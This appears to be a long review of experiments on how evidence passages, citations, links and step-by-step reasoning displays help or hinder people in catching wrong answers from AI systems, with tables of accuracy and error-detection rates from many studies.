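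Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, adapted explanations to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The adaptive system gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high. In tests with doctors and with lay people answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes rejecting correct advice, by up to 38%. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people.

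People also had to say how much they trusted the system after every case, just after seeing the right answer. In most real settings, nobody knows the right answer that soon. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behavior instead of asking, but the estimates were not accurate enough.

The largest recent experiments also tested ways of choosing the form of help. Harvard's engineering school describes a 2026 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which 316 people, and then 964 in a second experiment, chose exercise programs for fictional patients. Software decided whether to show each person a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, based on their skill, how much they enjoyed thinking and the AI's confidence. In both experiments, people were significantly more accurate when the software chose the help to maximize accuracy than when they always saw a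 recommendation with an explanation. Because the software could withhold the answer, part of the gain may come from people working out more cases themselves rather than from better checking of the AI's answers.

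## Pointing to the evidence for an answer

For some questions, software can show evidence that settles the answer, whereas even a filtered highlight gives the reviewer only clues. If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace, a reviewer who knows nothing about Einstein can confirm it from one sentence in a reliable biography.

In experiments, short passages from Wikipedia helped people reject more wrong answers and accept more correct ones. Explanations from language models have helped less, because people tend to believe them whether or not they are right. Links to sources help somewhat, but many people never open them.

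### Why a passage can settle a fact but not a sentiment

Fok and Weld compare two displays that look almost the same. In one, a system answers a question about Einstein's birthplace and highlights the words in an encyclopedia entry that settle it. In the other, a system labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. This highlight is misleading because the review goes on to call the film terrible.

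One reliable statement is enough to establish a person's birthplace, whatever the rest of the article says. But the sentiment of a review depends on the whole text, so a phrase the system didn't highlight can outweigh one it did.

The limits that applied to the mazes apply here too. A passage that gives one river's length can't show that the river is the longest in the world, and a passage that fails to support an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong. A passage that does support an answer can still mislead people if the source is wrong.

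### Passages from Wikipedia

González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, tested evidence passages directly on the accept-or-reject task. Their system answered questions that people had typed into Google, using a standard method:

1. Split Wikipedia into passages of about 100 words or word fragments.
2. Use one neural network to turn the question $q$ into a list of numbers, $E_Q(q)$, and another to turn each passage $p$ into a list of the same length, $E_P(p)$.
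3. Retrieve the passages with the highest similarity, $\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)$.
4. Use a third network to score each retrieved passage and each short span of words within it.
5. Multiply the two scores and give the span with the highest product as the answer.

This makes the explanation easy to produce, because the system can show the passage that the answer came from. But the passage always contains the answer, even when the answer is wrong, so the reviewer has to check whether the passage connects the answer to the question.

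The study had seven groups of 75 crowd workers. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Accepting a correct answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer earned nothing. Some groups heard the answers in a synthetic voice, like a voice assistant's, while others read them on a screen.

| What people got with the answer | Accuracy | Errors detected | False rejections |
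|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score, spoken | 68.1% | 60% | 24% |
| Confidence score and one sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 66% | 15% |
| Confidence score and one sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 68% | 19% |
| Confidence score and a paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 70% | 15% |

(The false-rejection rates follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were correct.)

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the spoken sentence. The sentence raised error detection by 6 percentage points and reduced false rejections. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these rates rises from about 1.0 to 1.5, so people became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Boxes on matching bird parts, by contrast, mostly made people more willing to reject answers. The on-screen results look at least as good, but no group saw only the confidence score on a screen, so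 part of that gain could come from reading instead of listening.

Longer evidence helped only when people read it on screen. A spoken paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds, and people who heard one were right 70.4% of the time, not significantly more often than people who heard only the confidence score. The researchers also wrote summaries by hand that fit more of the paragraph's content into the length of one sentence. Listeners can't go back over such dense text as easily as readers can, and those who heard the summaries were right 71.3% of the time, significantly less often than those who heard the original sentence.

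The study probably overstates how much the passages help, because the researchers removed ambiguous questions and cases where the answer was correct but the passage failed to justify it. In normal use, those cases would cause careful reviewers to reject correct answers.

Even with the best display, people accepted 30% of wrong answers, and many of these mistakes were on the same questions. In 60 to 65% of the misleading cases, the passage made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar but doesn't mention adoption. In another 30 to 35%, the passage shared words with the question. Many people accepted the system's answer that baseball's National League has 30 teams, even though the quoted sentence gives 30 as the total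 for two leagues and 15 for each.

A designer could address the second kind of mistake by highlighting the words that answer the question, and 40% of the people who read paragraphs asked for highlights. But highlighting "30 teams play in the National League" would make the mistake worse. To avoid that, the software would have to identify the right words, which the system in this case had failed to do.

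The earlier quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, *What can AI do for me*, suggests that the best display also depends on the reader. It analyzed 1,983 answers from 30 trivia enthusiasts and 600 from 30 crowd workers. For each question, software randomly turned three aids on or off: a list of the computer's guesses with scores, snippets from the documents behind its top guess, and highlights on words shared by the question and the documents.

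The snippets improved accuracy most for crowd workers, while highlights on the question improved it most for enthusiasts. Showing snippets and highlights together helped enthusiasts even more but gave crowd workers no further improvement, perhaps because they had too much to read while the question was still appearing.

One question was about an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax, and the snippet named Thoreau and described his refusal. Three enthusiasts who saw the snippet answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. Without it, nobody answered correctly before 72% had appeared. Another snippet, which said that the preface to Copernicus's book was "not actually by him", led three enthusiasts to reject the computer's correct guess.

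With help, the crowd workers answered about as early as the enthusiasts but less accurately, which suggests that they trusted the computer too much. But the study measured the accuracy of people's answers, not how many of the computer's wrong guesses they rejected.

### Quoting a source or writing an explanation

A language model can read the passages and briefly explain what they show. This saves the reviewer time, but the reviewer then relies on the model having read them correctly.

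Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this by asking 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims about topics in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and each one required at least two sentences of evidence. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions with 16 people each.

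One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. A third saw the claims with an explanation generated from the same ten paragraphs by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model's verdict was right for 78% of claims. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

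| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Ten paragraphs and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about equally well with the explanation (74%) and with the paragraphs (73%), but they took 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, they accepted it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, so the mistakes don't seem to have made them suspicious.

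Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised accuracy on claims with wrong explanations only from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim. They were clearly reading the paragraphs, and most of those who overruled a wrong explanation said they had relied on them. But people who saw the paragraphs without the explanation got 54% of the same claims right. The source seems to influence people less once they have read a confident summary.

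The figures in the last column are imprecise because each comes from only about 70 decisions, with 16 people per group and a wrong explanation for about one claim in five. The people who saw only paragraphs had no AI answer to accept or reject, so their result shows how well people judge claims from evidence, not how well evidence helps them spot a mistake in an answer they can see.

### Showing evidence against the answer

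When GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw arguments for both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, people who saw both sides did worse, at 73% compared with 87%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Showing both sides gains 21 points on claims that the model gets wrong and loses 14 points on claims that it gets right. If the model is right for a share $M$ of claims, the gain outweighs the loss only when

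$$21\,(1-M) > 14\,M$$

which means that $M$ must be below 60%. For a more accurate model, showing both sides lowers total accuracy, though it may still be sensible if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

The weakness of the design is that GPT-3.5 could argue well for false statements. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third. A reader without the source had to guess which was accurate. In their written comments, people most often said that they had chosen the more convincing side (42%). In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer, which was a useful sign that the model couldn't argue for the other one.

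People who saw both arguments did not do significantly better than people who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs. If a good source is available, quoting evidence for each side is probably safer than asking a model to invent a case for each.

### Links, quotations and data fields

Chatbots often put links under their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the links from the effect of the explanation above them. The study's 308 participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers picked 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

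Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong on four of them. The chatbot gave its answer alone, with a one-paragraph explanation from GPT-4o, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links.

| What came with the answer | Errors detected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
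| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Without help, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, because the questions were chosen so that the wrong answer looked more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links alone made people reject more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, but people with links still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

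Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the gain in error detection. It also reduced false rejections, so the better display again depends on the model's accuracy. At the rates in the table, links alone give higher total accuracy only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. For someone who cares mainly about catching errors, links alone are better however accurate the model is.

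The explanations did sometimes reveal that the chatbot was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the chatbot answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. This comparison includes only three contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. But Si and colleagues found something similar. When people overruled a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41%). Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave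 reviewers with fewer warnings.

A reviewer can check a quotation in seconds, but checking three links means opening them and searching each page. No experiment here compares a quotation with a link to the same source. A short quotation can leave out context, so it makes sense to link it to the full page. The experiments also didn't vary the number of sources. Between 20 and 45% of the people who got explanations in González and colleagues' study wanted more than one source, though a second source adds little if it copied the first.

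When the source is a table of data, software can point to the exact cell. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) introduces SymGen, a method in which the model writes a reference to a data field instead of typing the value. Suppose a basketball table has a "home points" field that contains 112. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder for that field, and the software fills in the number. The reader can then see where the 112 came from.

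This rules out copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong field. For example, a sentence that says a player scored 12 points might refer to the field for rebounds. Readers can easily see that mistake if they check the reference. Without references, they might have to search through hundreds of fields, since the researchers' sports examples averaged 644 fields each.

In a user study, people took about a fifth less time to check a text with references (1.98 minutes) than one without (2.50 minutes). They also reported slightly more confidence and less effort with references. These results don't show that people caught more errors, and greater confidence is only good if it is justified.

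A related method for questions that contain their own facts, such as math word problems, shows how pointing to evidence can go wrong. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", has the model mark the key facts in the question and then the places in its answer that use them. A reader can match each highlighted number in the answer with the same number in the question.

The highlights helped people recognize correct answers, but also tended to make people believe that wrong answers were right. The highlights show that the model used the facts in the question, but a model can copy all the numbers correctly and still combine them wrongly.

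*HoT* also estimates that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of questions and five models. The estimate uses the formula

$$P = M_c H_c + (1-M_c) H_i$$

where $M_c$ is the share of questions that the model gets right, $H_c$ is how often people judge its correct answers correctly, and $H_i$ is how often they judge its wrong answers correctly. Because the models are right on most questions, $H_c$ dominates the result. Suppose highlights raise $H_c$ by 5 points and lower $H_i$ by 15. If the model is right 90% of the time, the estimate rises by 3 points, even though people detect far fewer errors. If the model is right 70% of the time, the estimate falls by 1 point. The reported gain is therefore compatible with more overreliance, and a designer who wants to catch errors needs to look at $H_i$ separately.

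### How citations fail

A citation can fail because the source doesn't support the claim, because the source is wrong or incomplete, or because nobody opens it.

A model can misreport its sources even when they contain the right evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 had all the necessary evidence in its ten paragraphs for 81.5% of claims, but it still reached the wrong verdict on about 20% of those. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which popular AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support, and ChatGPT invented sources. The links in Kim and colleagues' own experiment, collected from the AI search engine Perplexity in mid-2024, were all real and relevant, so the experiment tested links under favorable conditions. Bad links could make a wrong answer look well researched.

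**The source is wrong or incomplete.** A careful reviewer may then confirm a false answer. When the paragraphs in Si and colleagues' study lacked some of the necessary evidence, GPT-3.5's error rate rose from about 20% to 32%, and people became less accurate too.

Rates like these depend on the model, the subject and the collection of sources, so figures from 2023 are a poor guide to a new system. A designer can measure the new system's rates by taking a random sample of cited claims and checking whether each source supports its claim, then whether the source itself is right. Counting the two failures separately is important because they need different remedies. For example, better quotations can expose an unsupported claim but not an error in the source.

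**People often don't open the sources.** Kim and colleagues found that people opened at least one link in only 26% of the tasks that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time. Participants earned the same amount whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to spend extra time. In a preliminary study where 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the rate was 64%, but people may be more careful than usual when they know a researcher is listening.

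When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link to a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. They still accepted 63% of wrong answers, perhaps because they looked at the wrong part of the page or at only one of three links. This is another reason to quote the decisive words.

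People report more checking than the low click rate in the experiment suggests. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said that they check AI output at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources, which could include web searches as well as the links in the answer. The survey covered all kinds of use, including work where mistakes are costly, so its figures don't contradict the experiment's click rate. But the share of people who say they check at least sometimes is a poor estimate of how often people check a given answer.

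The reasons people gave for not checking fit the cost-benefit model from the maze experiments. Some used AI only for unimportant things, some trusted it, and some said checking would defeat the purpose of using a fast tool. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, which catches absurd answers but misses the plausible ones, like Saint Anthony, that misled people most.

### Matching each claim with its evidence

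Some newer interfaces try to make citations more precise by splitting an answer into separate claims and showing the evidence for each. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built one for researchers who use a language model to answer questions about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model extracts the claims from every paper, and a search program finds the sentences that support each one.
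2. When the model answers a question, a second call to a language model splits the answer into claims.
3. The software selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer.

The reader can see which claims in the answer have a match. The display also lists relevant claims that the papers make but the answer omits. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions, because they only point to support for what the answer says. When a summary is one-sided, the omitted claims may be the most important evidence.

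The matching depends on automatic steps that make mistakes. In tests on two existing sets of claims, the extraction step recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Those sets are imperfect standards, but a claim with no match in the display may still have support. Answers also took about 90 seconds to appear.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Each person edited two drafts about Mars exploration that a language model had written, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that linked sentences to the original text.

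| Measure | Linked sentences | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but left just as much of its text unchanged. The researchers suggest that people didn't edit more because the interface took effort to learn and they had only about 20 minutes per task.

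None of these measures shows whether people found more errors. Correcting a false number changes very little of the text, and a person can rewrite every sentence without correcting it. Measuring error detection would have required knowing which claims in the drafts were false and counting how many of them people corrected.

The system in *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows people the evidence before the answer, so that they can form a view first. It answers questions about food and health from a database of relationships that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. People can also trace an answer back through the database to a sentence in the original paper, and correct the search if it went wrong.

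Lee and colleagues put the evidence first because of how five students used a simpler version, which showed the answer beside two tables of evidence. The students tended to start from the answer and trust the tables too readily. In one example, a question about spinach and gout, the system had failed to search for spinach. The only sign was that spinach was missing from a table, which is easy to overlook.

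Six people with food-science experience then used the full system. Some traced mismatches back to the search and noticed gaps in the database. This was an observational study without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how many errors the design helps people catch. It did reveal that, with any display of evidence, reviewers can't tell from the screen that an answer is incomplete if the evidence omits a relevant fact they don't already know.

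## Laying out a model's reasoning so that each step can be checked

Some answers, such as the floor area of a particular bathroom, can't be looked up, so a reviewer has to check the calculation behind them. Language models usually write out a calculation before or with their answer, and the reviewer can work through this reasoning trace. The trace may not reflect how the model really reached its answer, but if every step is right and none is missing, the answer is right too.

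In one experiment, displays that broke short arithmetic solutions into steps and made the numbers easier to follow helped people find planted errors. Two other studies added structure to the text of the solution itself. Neither found clear evidence that this helped people catch mistakes, though some people liked the structured text.

### From a paragraph to a display

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, give the example of a bathroom floor with 10 tiles along its width and 20 along its length. Each tile is 6 inches across, and the question is how many square feet the floor covers. Here is a solution with an invented error, written as plain text:

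> Each tile is 6 inches, so the width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 and the length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12. The area is therefore 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

All the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who only redoes the sums will accept the answer. A display for checking would also show where each number comes from:

| Step | Goal | Calculation | Source of the numbers |
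|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Width in inches | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 tiles along the width, 6 inches per tile |
| 2 | Length in inches | 20 × 6 = 120 | 20 tiles along the length, 6 inches per tile |
| 3 | Width in feet | 60 ÷ 12 = 5 | Step 1, 12 inches in a foot |
| 4 | Length in feet | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 | Step 2, **10 tiles along the width** |
| 5 | Area | 5 × 12 = 60 | Steps 3 and 4 |

The last column shows that step 4 divides by a tile count instead of the number of inches in a foot. The correct length is 10 feet, and the correct area is 50 square feet.

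Zhou and colleagues built their displays in three stages:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps and labels the facts, formulas, calculations and intermediate results in each.
2. A fixed template sets where each kind of content goes on the page, so that differences in the model's wording don't change the layout.
3. A second language model combines the labeled content with the template to produce an interactive web page.

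The problem and a short summary of its quantities appear on the left, and the solution appears on the right. Each quantity keeps the same color everywhere, so a reader can trace a value such as 6 inches from the problem to the steps that use it. Buttons let the reader move forward and back through the solution.

The researchers made three versions. One shows the steps as text. Another looks like a simple computer program, with one line per step and a panel listing each variable's current value. The third is a graph, with quantities as boxes and operations as lines between them.

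The model writes the labels, so it can get them wrong. It could label the 10 in step 4 "inches in a foot", and the display would look consistent, though the reviewer would at least have a short false statement to catch. Color can also mislead. In the study of highlighted reasoning, matching highlights tended to make people believe wrong answers.

### Four displays of the same solutions

Zhou and colleagues tested the displays on 125 university students, with about 31 in each of four groups. Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school math problems, and each solution had four to seven steps. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, one of each of these kinds:

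- a wrong calculation
- a wrong count
- a wrong value from the problem
- a step that contradicts another
- a missing step
- an invented fact
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- a wrong formula

Students who rejected a solution also had to name the step that was wrong.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time |
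|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like view | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The number of solutions people judged correctly did not differ significantly among the three, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is the best choice. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not significant either.

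The paper's abstract calls the figures in the first column error-detection rates, but they also count the one correct solution. With nine wrong solutions out of ten, a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. If $D$ is the error-detection rate and $C$ is the share of correct solutions that people accepted, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,D + 0.1\,C$$

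Because $C$ must lie between 0 and 100%, $D$ must have been between 70.6% and 81.7% for plain text and between 84.0% and 95.1% for the graph. People therefore detected more errors with the graph. The study can't show whether they also rejected more correct solutions, because each person saw only one correct solution.

The results for identifying the wrong step are more convincing, because someone who rejects everything still has to find that step among four to seven, and guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time. The graph's lead over plain text was also larger on this measure, at 19 points.

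However, the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of the three are presumably misprints. The comparisons between pairs of displays have their own statistics and don't have this problem.

Compared with plain text, the interactive displays also added a second panel, a summary, colors and playback buttons, and any of these could have produced the gain. The study doesn't show which kinds of error the displays expose best. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between displays for any single kind of error, but each person saw only one example of each kind, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

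### Six ways of writing the solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about structure. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, each produced by a different way of prompting the model. In the error-checking part of the study, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, with an error planted in some of them.

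The table gives raw counts because the groups are small. False alarms are false rejections. "Error located" covers only people who named a step as wrong.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Errors detected | Error located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
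| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

(The other five participants saw no difference between the formats.)

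People located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms when they read plain step-by-step text. They did much worse on both with the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution. But they noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, so the study gives no reason to think that any format helps people detect more errors than the others.

The gap in false alarms between plain text and the plan format is weak evidence, because it is only two people against five. Chance would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time. The gap in how often people located the error is too large to dismiss as chance, but it could come from the particular errors used. The researchers planted errors in only six solutions in the plan format, so one or two confusing ones could have lowered its score considerably. The errors in that format may have been harder to identify, since none of the 12 people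 who found the wrong step classified the error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text.

A plan might also make errors harder to locate because it describes the same work twice. If a mistaken division by 10 appears in both the plan and the solution, a reviewer could reasonably identify either step as the error. The study didn't test this explanation.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' study, structure helped people find errors, while Lim and colleagues' results suggest that it can make errors harder to find. The studies changed different things, which explains much of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed the display. Lim and colleagues showed every format as static text and changed how the model wrote the solution, which also changed its length and wording. A designer could follow both results by asking the model for a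 plain step-by-step solution and showing it in an interactive display.

The studies also differed in how much room they left for improvement. Zhou and colleagues' students judged only 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text. Lim and colleagues' participants detected nearly every error in every format, probably in part because they saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had already read a correct version could notice the changed step in the next one, but most reviewers have no correct version to compare.

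The test material differed between formats, which adds to the uncertainty. For factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two formats, the smaller questions and the general template, so the mix of errors in those two differed from the mix in the other four. Participants also gave only one judgment each for most formats, while Zhou and colleagues collected ten per person for a single display.

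Both studies used planted errors, which may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues planted nine kinds of error and Lim and colleagues only two (wrong calculations and wrong premises), so neither study shows how well people would handle the mix of errors in real use.

On balance, Zhou and colleagues' result is the stronger of the two for short arithmetic solutions. Lim and colleagues' result is a reason to test a plan or template before adding it, but it isn't strong evidence that plans cause people to miss errors.

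### Solutions rewritten for the reader

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, August 2026) tested an interactive design and did not find a benefit, which suggests that interaction alone is not enough. In this design, a language model writes solutions in which each step contains everything a reader needs to check it. The model labels each step's goal, premises and partial result, and marks which earlier steps it depends on. Readers can click on part of the solution to highlight everything that part depends on. If they find a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model redoes the solution from there.

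The study compared this display with ordinary step-by-step text. Each of the 80 participants checked two correct and two wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. The mistakes were the model's own, which makes the test more realistic than one with planted errors.

| Measure | Rewritten steps | Ordinary text | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
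| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% | No |
| Wrong solutions corrected after feedback | 36% | 60% | No |

People liked the new display more but were no better at detecting mistakes with it, and perhaps worse. The last row includes only participants who had correctly recognized at least one mistake. These were 13 of the 37 people with the new display (35%) and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text (56%), a difference just short of statistical significance. The two groups also saw solutions from different prompts, so one group's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

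Schröppel suggests that length may have canceled out the benefits. Making every step self-contained increased the model's output from 345 to roughly 1,090 tokens (words or word fragments). Some of the increase was hidden markup, but the reasoning was also longer. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' displays added little to the reasoning and mostly showed it in smaller pieces.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (March 2026), a small study of answer length, Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. Seven were wrong because the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact.

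| Length of the answer | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length. But the study had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, an average of two or three per length. The researchers also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the medium-length mistakes may have been easier to notice for other reasons. The study is a reason to test length, but it doesn't support any particular word limit.

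The study's more useful finding is how often people accepted a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning above it. Many participants did notice this kind of break in their written comments, and one described "a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the steps from the conclusion so that contradictions are easier to see. A display could show the last step beside the final answer and prompt the reviewer to check whether the two agree, though none of these studies tested that.

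### Where step-by-step checking breaks down

Checking a step requires knowing enough to judge it. Almost any adult can confirm that a foot has 12 inches, but few can confirm a step in an advanced chemistry problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates who knew the basics but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. About 25 people used each display, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

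| What people saw with the answer | Errors detected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| The full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% |
| A summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

(These rates follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.)

The full trace helped people accept correct answers but not detect wrong ones. People caught slightly more errors with the arguments for and against, but the 6-point gain could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because people were right 60.4% of the time with either the arguments or the full trace.

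A missing step in a chain of reasoning is hard to notice, even when the subject requires no specialist knowledge. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation, with an image and a chain of reasoning. The researchers had removed a key step from some of the chains, and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had no error.

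Splitting a solution into steps may not help people notice a missing step, because the display shows only what the model wrote. If the tile solution skipped the conversion to feet and multiplied 60 by 120, each remaining step would be correct, but the answer would be in square inches. Showing the unit beside every number would make the missing conversion visible. For other tasks, a designer might list the steps a complete solution needs, much as PaperTrail lists relevant claims that an answer leaves out.

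Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Confident phrases like "without doubt" made the odds of people reporting an error about 40% lower than neutral wording did, but didn't change how much people said they trusted the system. A template that keeps the calculations and drops such phrases would remove this effect.

Long traces are another problem, because models trained to reason at length can write dozens or hundreds of steps, while Zhou and colleagues' solutions had at most seven. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) grouped long traces into phases with short summaries that readers could expand. In a study with 18 people, this improved their understanding of the reasoning and reduced the effort they reported, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors. The researchers dropped a graph design after a pilot study because crossing lines gave it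 no advantage in dense traces. The graph that did best in Zhou and colleagues' study may therefore be a poor choice for long traces.

Software can also point reviewers to suspicious steps. ReasonDiag, which Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *When the Chain Breaks*, checks facts against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. In 13 traces, it found 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about two false warnings for every real error. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it highly, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether they found more errors with it. Some found the links between steps unreadable when there were many.

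### Choosing a display

For short calculations, the best-supported design keeps the model's solution brief, shows it one step at a time beside the problem, and makes each number easy to trace back to its source. Extra plans, templates and repeated context give the reviewer more to read, and studies so far don't show that they improve error detection. A graph is worth testing if the solution has only a few steps. For longer reasoning traces, summaries that expand into the original text are easier to navigate, but nobody has yet shown that they help reviewers find more errors.

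The designer should also ask test reviewers to identify which step is wrong, as Zhou et al. and Lim et al. did. This shows whether reviewers have found the mistake or are just suspicious. In Lim et al.'s study, formats that performed almost identically on error detection differed widely in how well people could locate the error.

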